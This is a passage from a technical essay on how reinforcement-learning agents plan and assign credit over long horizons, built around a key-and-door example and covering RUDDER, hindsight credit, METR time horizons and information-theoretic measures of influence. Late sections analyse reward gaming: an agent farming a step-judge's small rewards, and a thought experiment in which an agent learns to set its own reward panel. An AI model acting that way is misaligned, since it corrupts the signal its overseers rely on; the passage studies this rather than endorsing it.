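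Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect a planner's choice. With γ = 0.5 the effective horizon is only two steps, but the planner in the key example still prefers the right key. A planner that plans only three steps ahead has no preference. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, defines a forecast horizon as a look-ahead long enough that nothing beyond it could change the present decision. In the key example the shortest forecast horizon is four steps, if nothing after the door depends on the key.

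A planner can use a shorter search if it can estimate the value of the state where the search stops. Suppose it searches only to the end of the first room, but has learned from experience that a matching key is worth 0.81 there. It multiplies this by the 0.9 chance of getting through the room and gets 0.729, the same as the full calculation. A rough estimate may be enough, since a planner that valued the matching key at 0.6 and the wrong key at 0.1 would still choose correctly. In such a system, the information about the door is in the learned values, and an observer who looked only at the search would think the agent was planning one room ahead.

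A system can also look ahead only during training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that a learned world model can support planning while the agent acts, or provide simulated experience for improving a policy in advance. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, takes the second approach. Its standard version imagines 15 steps ahead during training, then acts through a learned policy without planning, according to *HaM-World* (2026).

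Planners that search while acting usually replan after every step, a method called model predictive control. They carry out the first action of the best plan, observe the result and plan again from there. In the key example, such a planner would notice after each room whether it still had the key. But replanning helps only with errors the agent discovers while it can still correct them. If a faulty model leads the agent to take the blue key to a red door, observing the rooms accurately won't help, because the agent can't go back for another key.

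Looking further ahead can also make a planner worse. *HaM-World* reports an experiment that varied the planning horizon on four control tasks while keeping the trained model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual horizon of six, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The planner replanned from a real observation at every step, but this didn't remove the harm from planning far ahead with an imperfect model.

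### What happens when the model is wrong

A small error in a planner's model can produce a large error in its predictions over a long chain. Suppose the model has a loss rate of 0.05 per room when the true rate is 0.1. For three rooms, the planner predicts a 0.857 chance of reward, when the true chance is 0.729. For thirty rooms, its prediction of 0.215 is about five times the true chance of 0.042. The ratio grows with every room, but the absolute gap peaks at about 0.26 at thirteen rooms and then shrinks, because both chances are approaching zero.

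This error never leads the planner to take the wrong key, because that key is worth nothing at any loss rate. It matters when the planner must choose between the right key and something else of value, such as the coin worth 0.5. Without discounting, the right key is the better choice in a corridor of up to six rooms, but the mistaken planner still prefers it in one of up to thirteen. From seven to thirteen rooms, it gives up a certain 0.5 for a smaller expected reward.

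A discount factor of about 0.947 per room would fix the problem, since 0.947 × 0.95 is about 0.9. The planner would then make the right choice for an owner who doesn't discount. But this works only because the model underestimates the loss rate. If the loss rate in the model were 0.15, discounting would make the planner's decisions worse.

Jiang and colleagues give a more general reason for using a shorter horizon, which applies even when the errors are not systematically optimistic. A planner that estimates its model from limited data and then acts as if the estimate were correct can overfit. For example, if a route that rarely leads to a high-reward state happened to work in two of the agent's five attempts, a planner with a long horizon might build its whole policy around that fluke.

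They show this by counting the policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy if there are no ties. The number never falls as γ increases, and for γ close enough to 1 it is at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that means at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, a poor one is more likely to look best by chance.

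Let γₑ be the discount factor that defines success in the task and γ the one that the planner uses. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and the planner has n samples of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss compared with the best policy is at most

(γₑ − γ)Rmax / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n],

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies at γ. The part before the plus sign is the cost of being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The part after it is the cost of trusting a faulty model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. With enough data, a long horizon is safe.

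The formula is more useful for showing the direction of these effects than for choosing a horizon. With ten states, two actions, fifty samples of each state-action pair, γ = 0.9, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, its value exceeds the largest possible loss, so the experiments are stronger evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and γₑ = 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 records it averaged less than 0.65, or an effective horizon of less than three steps.

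Those tasks probably favour short horizons more than many real ones do. They offer rewards in every state, and each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice fade quickly. In the key example, by contrast, a horizon of less than four steps is useless, however poor the planner's data. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of a task's rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead varies the horizon from state to state, according to how much model error accumulates around each one.

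The problem remains even with a perfect model if the planner can explore only a small part of that model. Jiang and colleagues also tested UCT, a search algorithm that samples possible futures, on a task too large to solve exactly. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled futures, an intermediate search depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. We should therefore expect systems to plan further ahead as they gain better models and more computing power, even if their goals stay the same.

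### Long plans with learned world models

The faulty model in the key example has a single wrong number, but a modern world model may have millions of learned parameters and predict the next camera image, or a compressed representation of it. To look 30 steps ahead, it usually predicts one step, treats that prediction as the real state, and predicts again. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) identifies this reuse of predictions as how local errors spread through a long plan.

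Prediction errors don't always grow at the same rate. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models over increasingly long predictions. MoSim was fairly accurate on short predictions, but its error then grew exponentially, while the error of three other models changed less. On a task with a spinning object, errors decreased as predictions got longer, probably because the object eventually came to rest and became easy to predict. How far ahead a model can predict accurately therefore depends partly on whether the environment magnifies small differences or erases them.

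A model's one-step accuracy can be a poor guide to how well an agent will plan with it. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a world model called LeWorldModel on a simple task with two rooms joined by a door. Singh's best version reached 94% of goals 25 frames ahead but only 26% of goals 100 frames ahead, even when allowed three times as many steps. Singh also compared three versions of the model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions did better on near goals. On distant goals, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, and the other two finished further from the goal than an agent acting at random.

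These results show that success with a near goal can be a poor predictor of success with a distant one. They come from one task and one training run per version, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. Success also depends on how the goals are defined. Singh kept the same model, planner and starting points but changed how the test constructed its goals, and success fell from 84% to 8%. Anyone testing whether a system can plan 100 steps ahead should use goals at that distance and report exactly how they were set.

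Several recent systems try to avoid feeding predictions back into the model. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) trains a model to predict the endpoint without generating the states in between. In the key example, the planner would estimate 0.729 from complete trips to the door instead of multiplying three single-room estimates. Errors in those estimates could then no longer compound, but the planner would need records of complete trips. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews these and other remedies, such as regularly correcting the prediction with new observations, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

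### Planning in longer steps

People who plan a trip abroad think about flights and hotels before they think about which foot to put forward. A planner can do something similar by treating a whole sequence of actions as one step. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use options, each of which consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop following it. The Bellman equation needs only small changes:

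V(s) = maxₒ [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o)V(s′)]

Here r(s, o) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects while following option o, and p(s′ | s, o) is the chance of stopping in state s′, discounted for the time taken. An ordinary action is an option that stops after one step. In the key example, "walk to the door" could be an option. With the matching key in hand and γ = 0.95, its expected reward is 0.95² × 0.729, or about 0.658, so the planner gets from the choice of key to the reward in two steps instead of four.

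A badly chosen option can slow planning. Sutton and colleagues tested a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway, where the shortest route to the hallway crossed an area with a penalty of 1 for each step. They gave a planner the four basic moves and one option for reaching the hallway. When the option took a detour around the penalties, planning was much faster than with the basic moves alone. When it took the shortest route, planning was slower than with the basic moves alone, perhaps because the option added a possibility to consider in every state and rarely helped. In every case, the planner eventually found the best policy.

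*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) applies the same idea to world models learned from images. A high-level planner uses a coarse model to find a series of intermediate states that lead to the goal. A low-level planner uses a more detailed model to find the movements that reach the first of these states, and both replan as new observations arrive. The high-level planner needs fewer predictions to cover the same distance, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate and there are far fewer plans to search.

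| Task | Success with one level | Success with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm picks up and places a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm picks up and places a box | 0% | 60% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

In the robot experiments, both planners used the same detailed model, so the difference comes from adding the higher level. Picking up a cup is hard for the single-level planner because the arm must first move away from its final position, and a planner that scores plans by how closely they resemble the goal image tends to reject that detour. The effect of distance is clearer in the block-pushing results, where the extra level adds 5 percentage points when the goal is 25 steps away and 44 when it is 75 steps away. Larger single-level models didn't close this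 gap. The robot still failed in about a third of its attempts, mainly through near misses and misjudged depth, which suggests that the coarse intermediate states sometimes leave out details the low-level planner needs.

This division of work also affects where an observer should draw the boundary around the agent. The low-level planner steers only towards an intermediate state a few steps ahead, and would pursue that state in the same way whatever the final goal was. An observer who treated this planner alone as the agent would conclude that the system has only short-range goals. If the agent includes both planners, its target is the final position of the cup.

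## Learning from reward that arrives late

Unlike the planner, a learner without a model has only a record of its past observations, actions and rewards. It faces the problem of credit assignment, which here means working out from that record that the action that mattered came four steps before the reward.

Credit assignment differs from exploration, which is the problem of finding the reward. An agent that picks at random gets the reward in 36% of its episodes, so it soon has successes to learn from. If the rack held a hundred keys and only one fitted, it would succeed in about 0.7% of episodes and would have nothing to assign credit for until the first success. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest using this distinction to diagnose failures. If an agent has had enough successes and still doesn't improve, the problem is its credit assignment, though nobody knows in general how many successes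 are enough.

### Four update rules

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the agent in the example always takes the right key, never loses it and doesn't discount future rewards. It starts with a value of 0 for every room and completes three episodes, each with a reward of 1.

Monte Carlo learning waits for the end of the episode. It then moves the value of every state the agent visited towards the return G that followed:

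V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap between the current estimate and its target that each update closes. With α = 0.5, every room's estimated value goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875.

One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after each step instead. It moves the value of a state towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state:

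V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the TD error. The rule resembles the Bellman equation but uses one observed step instead of the known probabilities. In the first episode, only the third room's value changes, because only that room is followed directly by a reward. The second room's value changes in the second episode, when the third room already has a value, and the first room's value changes in the third episode.

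| Learning rule | First room | Second room | Third room |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD, after 1 episode | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One-step TD, after 2 episodes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One-step TD, after 3 episodes | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Eligibility traces (λ = 0.8), after 3 episodes | 0.725 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Monte Carlo, after 3 episodes | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The choice of key comes one step before the first room. After three successes, the one-step learner still gives that choice a value of 0, and the fourth success raises it to only 0.0625.

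The learning rate, α, determines how much a longer delay slows learning. With α fixed at 0.5, the estimated value of a choice four steps from the reward reaches half its true value after 7 successes, while a choice ten steps away needs 19. If the learner takes plain averages instead, so that α is 1/n at the nth visit, the nearer choice needs 21 successes and the farther one about 8,700. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove a similar general result in *RUDDER*: the number of TD updates needed to correct a wrong starting value grows exponentially with the delay.

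Eligibility traces let a reward reach several earlier states at once. Each state has a trace e(s), which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step. The learner then applies each TD error δ to all states in proportion to their traces:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

With λ = 0.8, the first success already gives the three rooms values of 0.32, 0.4 and 0.5. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives the same values as Monte Carlo in this example.

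These rules learn values, which the agent then uses to choose its actions. A policy-gradient method changes the policy directly. If the numbers θ determine the policy π, the basic update for each action a that the agent took is

θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇log π(a | s)

Moving θ along the gradient ∇log π(a | s) makes action a more likely in state s. The baseline b is the return the agent would expect on average, so the update makes the action more likely if its return is above b and less likely if it is below.

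Suppose the loss rate is the usual 0.1 per room and the agent starts with an even chance of taking either key. Let θ be its log-odds of taking the right one. With α = 0.5 and a baseline of 0.3645, a success raises θ by 0.16. Taking the wrong key and failing also raises θ, by 0.09, because the update makes the agent less likely to take the wrong key again. But taking the right key and losing it lowers θ by 0.09, so bad luck makes the agent less likely to take the right key next time. On average, θ rises by 0.09 per episode. Without a baseline, the average change would be the same, but the standard deviation of each change would be 0.12 instead of 0.08.

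### The price of waiting for the whole return

Monte Carlo and policy-gradient methods adjust the choice of key in a single update, however long the corridor is. These updates are noisy because the return also includes rewards from everything else that happened in the episode.

Suppose each room also has two bowls with an apple under one of them. The agent guesses which bowl, and finding the apple is worth 1. These guesses have nothing to do with the key, but each one adds 0.25 to the variance of the return. With three such rooms, a Monte Carlo learner needs about 13 attempts with each key before the difference between their average returns is twice its standard error. With thirty such rooms, and no further risk to the key after the third room, it needs about 115. The variance and the amount of experience needed both grow with the number of decisions in between.

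One random late reward can also make the estimates of many earlier states noisier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the number of affected states can grow exponentially with the delay, then linearly once there are few new states left to affect.

One-step TD learning avoids most of this noise because the update for the key uses the estimated value of the next state instead of the actual apples. But it works only if the agent can tell the relevant states apart. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two choices lead to states that look the same to the agent. In our corridor, this would happen if the agent couldn't see which key it was carrying. Both keys would lead to the same apparent state with the same average value, so one-step updates would never favour either key. Monte Carlo updates would still work, because they link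 the choice to the return without using the states in between.

### Why closeness in time is a poor guide

Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods, but they assign credit according to how recent each step is. With λ = 0.8, the step through the third room has a trace of 1 when the reward arrives, and the choice of key has a trace of 0.512. The learner therefore gives about twice as much credit to the step through the third room, which any agent would have taken, as to the choice of key.

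Giving more credit to recent actions may be reasonable once an agent goes straight to its goal, but agents don't do this early in training. Pignatelli and colleagues describe an agent that picks up a key, makes hundreds of random, unnecessary moves, and then happens to reach the goal. A method that credits actions for being recent gives more credit to those moves than to picking up the key.

They also distinguish two causes of delay. Sometimes the early action leads to reward only if the agent then does other things correctly, such as carrying the key to the door and opening it. In other cases the result takes a long time to appear, and nothing the agent does in the meantime affects it. The learner then has to give later decisions no credit, so this is where crediting the most recent actions is most misleading.

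*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that ordinary action values and advantages credit actions for being close to the reward instead of for causing it. (An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the actions the policy might take in that state.) In its example, a student gets a good grade, and the credit should go to studying, not to turning over the returned test to see the mark.

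This seems right about discounted values and noisy estimates, but not about exact advantages without a discount. For the agent that picks at random, the right key has an advantage of 0.729 − 0.3645 = 0.3645, while looking under the left bowl has an advantage of 0, even in the room next to the door. So the main difficulty is learning the advantage from a limited number of episodes.

### Moving the reward to the action that earned it

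RUDDER, the method Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose, gives out the final reward early, at the steps where the expected return changes. Ideally, the reward for each step is the expected return after it minus the expected return before it. The table shows these rewards for an agent that picks at random and faces a red door.

| Event | Expected return before | Expected return after | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
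| Takes the red key | 0.3645 | 0.729 | +0.3645 |
| Takes the blue key | 0.3645 | 0 | −0.3645 |
| Carries the red key through the first room | 0.729 | 0.81 | +0.081 |
| Loses the red key in the first room | 0.729 | 0 | −0.729 |

In a successful episode, the redistributed rewards and the initial 0.3645 add up to 1, the original reward. Once the agent has its key, the later rewards average zero. In the first room, a 0.9 chance of gaining 0.081 balances a 0.1 chance of losing 0.729. The agent can therefore learn the value of each key by averaging the reward it gets for taking it, without waiting to reach the door.

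With these rewards, even a myopic learner comes to take the right key, because the rewards depend on a prediction of what happens at the door. An observer therefore can't assume that a learner with a short horizon will ignore distant outcomes.

The learner doesn't know the expected returns, so RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, to predict the final return at every step of a recorded episode. The change between consecutive predictions becomes the reward for that step, and a correction at the end makes the total match the actual return. Because the totals stay the same, the best policies do too, even if the network predicts badly. Adding a bonus for picking up keys, by contrast, could change which policies are best. Bad predictions can still slow learning by producing spurious rewards, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that the LSTM works poorly on very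 long sequences.

The RUDDER paper tests its method on a grid where the right first two moves give a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end of the episode, for a total of 100. Any other first two moves give 50 immediately and nothing later, and later moves make no difference. Q(λ), a TD method with eligibility traces, needed about 14,700 episodes on average to solve the task with a delay of 6 steps, and about 187,000 with a delay of 20. Two versions of RUDDER needed about 730 and 1,000 episodes at the shorter delay, and between 1,050 and 1,160 at the longer one.

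The advantage is large, but two details weaken it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe RUDDER as exponentially faster, but the figures for Q(λ) grow roughly with the square of the delay, and the grid also grew with the delay. They also left Monte Carlo learning out of this comparison, although they say it solves the task very fast. On another artificial task, where they did include Monte Carlo, RUDDER needed about 3,500 episodes at a delay of 10 and 3,900 at a delay of 35, while Monte Carlo needed 10,900 and 50,500.

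The results on video games are less clear. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and compared the two on 52 Atari games with three training runs each. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. A split of 29 to 23 could easily be chance. RUDDER did considerably better than PPO on Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which they had selected because high scores in these games depend on delayed rewards.

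Later methods redistribute the return in simpler ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides it equally among all the steps of the episode. In the key example, each of the four steps in a successful episode would receive 0.25. Taking the right key would then immediately earn 0.18 on average, and taking the wrong key would earn nothing. This difference is enough to learn the choice, but every step through a room gets as much credit as the choice does. RRD, a compromise, fits the return using randomly chosen parts of the episode.

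### Judging an action in hindsight

After an episode ends, the learner can estimate the probability that the agent took a particular action, given the outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues call this the hindsight probability, h, and compare it with π, the probability the policy originally gave that action. If h/π is 1, knowing the outcome doesn't change the probability of the action, so the action was irrelevant to the outcome. If the ratio is above 1, the action made the outcome more likely.

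Suppose the agent that picks at random reaches a red door and gets the reward. It must have taken the red key, so h is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the ratios are 2 and 0. For an action a in state x, the method weights each later reward Rₖ by the ratio for the state Xₖ in which the agent receives it:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[Σ γᵏ (h(a | x, Xₖ) / π(a | x)) Rₖ]

The expectation is over episodes in which the agent follows its usual policy, whichever action it takes first, so a single episode can update the values of both keys. Without discounting, this gives the correct values, 2 × 0.3645 = 0.729 for the red key and 0 for the blue one. The guesses under the bowls have a ratio of 1 with respect to the door, so the reward at the door and its noise drop out of the advantages of those guesses.

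The learner still has to estimate h. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this is ordinary supervised learning, in which a model is given the present state and a later one and predicts which action the agent took. Doing so from limited data was still an open problem. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also treats estimating the ratio as the main practical obstacle.

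A second version of the method uses the final return instead of a later state, and multiplies the return by 1 − π/h. This is simpler because the model has to handle only one number. For the red key it gives an average of 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.3645, which is the correct advantage. But the proof requires every action to have a positive hindsight probability for every possible return, and the blue key violates this because it never brings a reward of 1. Its advantage comes out as 0 instead of −0.3645, so a policy-gradient learner would get only half of the correct average update, though still in the right direction. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that their methods worked well on small diagnostic tasks designed to cause trouble for standard methods, but these tests are weak evidence about large systems.

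Pignatelli and colleagues describe two related ideas. Hindsight experience replay treats a failure at one goal as a success at another. If an agent brings a red key to a blue door, a learner that takes its goal as an input can still learn how to arrive with a red key, and can use this when the next door is red. Counterfactual credit assignment tries to separate skill from luck by accounting for later events that didn't depend on the action. If the agent would have dropped either key in the second room, the episode contains no evidence about which key was better, so the learner can leave its preference between them unchanged.

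### From near goals to distant ones

A learner may not need experience of distant outcomes if it can combine what it has learned about near ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that take a goal state as input. They say such a policy generalises over the horizon if being optimal for all nearby goals makes it optimal for distant ones too.

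The property that makes this possible is planning invariance. Let w be a waypoint on the best route from state s to goal g. A policy is planning-invariant if it acts in the same way whether it receives the goal or the waypoint:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

For instance, such a policy would take the red key at the rack whether its goal was "red door open" or "holding the red key in the first room".

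Myers and colleagues obtain planning invariance with a learned distance d between states that satisfies the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). The distance can differ by direction, since dropping a key is easier than getting it back. The policy always takes the action that brings it closest to the goal. They show that if this policy is optimal for every pair of states less than c apart, it is also optimal for pairs up to 2c apart, by way of a waypoint in between. Repeating the argument extends this to 4c and eventually to every distance. Without planning invariance, a policy that succeeds at nearby goals may still fail at distant ones.

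In practice each doubling of the distance introduces some error. Suppose the success rate is 1 at the starting distance and each doubling multiplies it by η. Myers and colleagues add up the success rates over all distances to get what they call the policy's reach:

Reach = 1 + η/(1 − 2η) if η < 1/2, and infinite otherwise.

A policy can have infinite reach and still rarely succeed at long distances. With η = 0.5, it succeeds only 1.6% of the time at 64 times the starting distance, and the sum is infinite only because the distances grow as fast as the success rate falls. With η = 0.9, it would succeed 53% of the time at that distance. The success rate of Singh's world-model planner fell from 94% to 26% over two doublings, which corresponds to an η of about 0.53.

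The theorem also requires the policy to handle nearby goals well from every starting state, so it implies nothing about parts of the environment the policy has never seen. Myers and colleagues report that some existing methods based on such distances do generalise this way in complex simulated tasks, though not perfectly. Training a system only on short tasks therefore doesn't necessarily limit it to short-range goals.

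### One reward for an episode or one for each step

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and using software tools, face the same problem on a larger scale. A coding agent may read files, edit them and run commands for a hundred steps before tests determine whether it succeeded. A common way to train such agents is to let them attempt the same task several times, subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward, and use the difference to weight the update for everything the agent wrote in that attempt. This is the policy gradient from earlier, with the attempts' average reward as the baseline.

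The method is simple, and the reward is hard to dispute if the tests are good, but every step gets the same credit. Suppose one of the hundred steps is the choice of key and the other 99 are irrelevant choices between two options. After four successes, the agent will have picked the right key all four times. It will also have picked the same option all four times at about 12 of the irrelevant choices, by chance, so those choices look just as important. After ten successes, the chance that any such coincidence remains is only about one in five. More attempts solve the problem, but collecting them is slow when each one lasts for hours.

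Rewards for individual steps can indicate the right action sooner, but someone has to produce them by hand or with a model that judges each step. A judge's small mistakes can add up. If a judge awards 0.01 whenever the agent inspects its key, an agent that inspects it eighty times receives 0.8, more than the 0.729 it can expect for taking the right key to the door.

Step rewards like RUDDER's avoid this particular failure because each is the difference between successive estimates of the same final reward, so an agent that raises the estimate and then lowers it again gains nothing. Deriving step rewards from predictions of the final outcome therefore seems safer than rewarding steps for looking good in themselves, if the designer wants the agent to serve that outcome.

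### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

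METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figure is only a lower bound. In March 2026, METR also made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for many uses. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of work, like the constant rate per room in the key example, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about five hours.

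Task length also differs from causal distance. A 16-hour programming task may consist of hundreds of small changes that the agent can each test within a minute, so it gets feedback at every step and never has to act for a distant result. Choosing a key takes a moment, but if the key stays safely clipped to a belt, the choice matters just as much when the door is a thousand rooms away. An agent with a five-minute time horizon could send an email that affects a decision next year. METR's measure shows how much work an agent can do without failing. To find out how far ahead the agent's actions matter, or whether it acts to bring about distant results, an observer needs the causal graph and tests of the agent's behaviour.

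### Does a trained policy pursue its reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on a reward does not necessarily want that reward. On his account, the training process uses reward to strengthen some ways of behaving over others, and the resulting policy may pursue something else that coincided with reward during training.

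The policy-gradient rule shows why a policy can learn from a late reward without representing it. The return G multiplies the update, but it needn't be an input to the policy. In the example with the keys, the policy's only input is the colour of the door. Training makes it more likely to take the matching key, whether it comes to represent the reward, an open door or just a pair of matching colours. All three representations produce the same choices, so they receive the same updates.

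Training selects for reward, but whether it eventually favors a policy that pursues reward depends on what the agent tries. In a thought experiment from the debate about Turner's essay, adapted here to our corridor, the reward comes from a panel of buttons some way beyond the door. In 99% of episodes, a machine sets the panel according to whether the door opened, and in the remaining 1% it sets the panel at random. An agent that always opens the door gets the reward 99.5% of the time, while one that also learned to set the panel correctly could get it every time.

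Training pushes the agent only very weakly towards learning this. If the agent goes to the panel in only one episode in a thousand, and always sets it correctly when it does, the average policy-gradient update towards doing so is about 36,000 times smaller than the update that first taught the agent to choose the right key. If pressing buttons at random usually made things worse, the early updates would discourage the agent from going to the panel, and it might have stopped going there by the time it was capable enough to understand the panel.

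This argument is weaker for agents built to explore, though that judgement rests on predictions rather than experimental results. The critic who proposed the experiment predicted that a standard policy-gradient agent would probably never learn to use the panel if random presses were penalised, but that a sizeable share of agents that learn a model of their environment would. The critic expected agents designed to seek out new experience, like those that succeed at games with rare rewards, to do better still. Turner replied that he would make roughly the same predictions. The critic then argued that largely the same changes that help agents with such games also make them behave as if reward motivated them. Turner doubted this. He hadn't studied the exploring agent the critic had in mind, but he didn't expect it to optimise reward in the cases his essay covers.

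Agents that plan are the hardest case for his view, because a planner that has learned to predict rewards searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and so in one sense it optimises reward. But the search uses the prediction, not the reward itself. If the door and the panel always matched in training, the planner's model may predict reward from an open door, and its plans will then lead to the door.

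The planner and a fixed policy respond differently when the door opens but the panel stays dark and no reward follows. After a few such episodes, the planner can correct its model and head for the panel in the next one, even if it has never received a reward for going there. A policy trained by the gradient rule alone would keep opening doors until it had happened to try the panel often enough for the updates to change its behaviour.

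## Measuring how much influence reaches the outcome

Whether an agent plans or follows a policy it learned earlier, the effect of its choice has to last until the outcome. In the key example, 72.9% of keys reach the door. A survival rate works for a key because the agent either still has it or doesn't. For an email, a price or a user's opinions, we need a measure that works for any kind of variable, and information theory provides one.

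### Bits of optimisation

Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble is now equally likely to be in any of the 4 slots at the bottom. This halves the number of possible positions twice, so Wentworth counts it as two bits of optimisation.

KL divergence extends the count to cases where the probabilities are unequal. Let P be the distribution of a variable with the agent at work and Q its reference distribution, which describes what we would expect without the agent's steering. Then

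KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over the values x that the variable can take. Each bottom slot has a probability of 1/4 after the shaking and had 1/16 before, so every logarithm is log₂ 4 = 2 and the total is 2 bits. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the agent sometimes brings about something that never happens under the reference.

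The number is also the average evidence per episode that an observer gets for the actual agent over the reference. Ten matches in a row have a 1/1024 chance under random choice, so they provide 10 bits of evidence against random choice.

### Why the bits can't increase along the chain

Wentworth proved that the number of bits can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. Let M be a layer and N the next one. The proof assumes that the agent and the reference differ only in how they choose actions, so that M leads to N with the same probabilities in both cases:

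P(N | M) = Q(N | M).

The chain rule for KL divergence lets us split the divergence of the pair (M, N) in two ways:

- the divergence of M, plus the average divergence of N once we know M;
- the divergence of N, plus the average divergence of M once we know N.

The average divergence of N given M is 0 by assumption, so the pair has the same divergence as M. The average divergence of M given N can't be negative, so the divergence of M is at least as large as that of N. Repeating the argument for every layer shows that the agent can't apply more bits to a distant target than to its own actions.

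A reviewer of Wentworth's post pointed out that Cover and Thomas had already proved the result in their textbook on information theory, where it helps to explain a version of the second law of thermodynamics. For example, after someone tidies a room, it drifts back towards the state it would have reached anyway unless someone keeps it tidy.

The reviewer also worried about the order of the layers, because some arrows in Wentworth's diagram ran backwards. Suppose a camera takes a picture of the agent's key after the second room, and half the pictures come out blank. If we treat the picture as a layer between the second and third rooms, some of the lost bits seem to come back in the third room. But the key reaches the third room without passing through the picture, so the picture fails the check for a valid layer. Wentworth replied that backward arrows are harmless as long as each layer separates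 everything before it from everything after it, which seems right.

### The key example, layer by layer

The natural comparison for an agent that always picks the key that matches the door is an agent that picks a key at random. A layer has to include both the key and the colour of the door. At the moment of choice, the matching agent produces only two combinations, red with red and blue with blue, each with probability 1/2. The random agent produces each of these with probability 1/4, so the matching agent applies log₂((1/2)/(1/4)) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

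After the first room, the matching agent still has its key with probability 0.9. That key is again twice as likely to match as under random choice, which contributes 1 bit. With probability 0.1 the agent has no key, which is just as likely for the random agent and so contributes 0 bits. The total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 bits, and each further room multiplies it by 0.9.

| Point in the chain | Bits, counting the key and the door's colour | Bits, counting the key alone |
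|---|---|---|
| Choice of key | 1 | 0 |
| After the first room | 0.9 | 0 |
| After the second room | 0.81 | 0 |
| After the third room | 0.729 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.396 | 0.396 |

The reward follows with probability 0.729 for the matching agent and 0.3645 for the random one, so the last row comes from

0.729 × log₂(0.729 / 0.3645) + 0.271 × log₂(0.271 / 0.6355) ≈ 0.396.

Nearly half of the bits that reach the door are lost there, because an observer who sees only the reward can't tell whether a missing reward means the key was lost earlier or was the wrong one. If the door buzzed whenever someone tried the wrong key, the outcome would keep all 0.729 bits. Without the buzz, the observer needs about 25 episodes to collect the 10 bits of evidence that ten observed choices would provide.

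In the right-hand column, the bits have no apparent source. The matching agent takes the red key half of the time and the blue key half of the time, as the random agent does, so the two have the same distribution of keys in every room, but their rewards differ. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption doesn't hold for the key alone. If we leave out the door's colour, the chance of reward for a given key depends on how the agent chose it.

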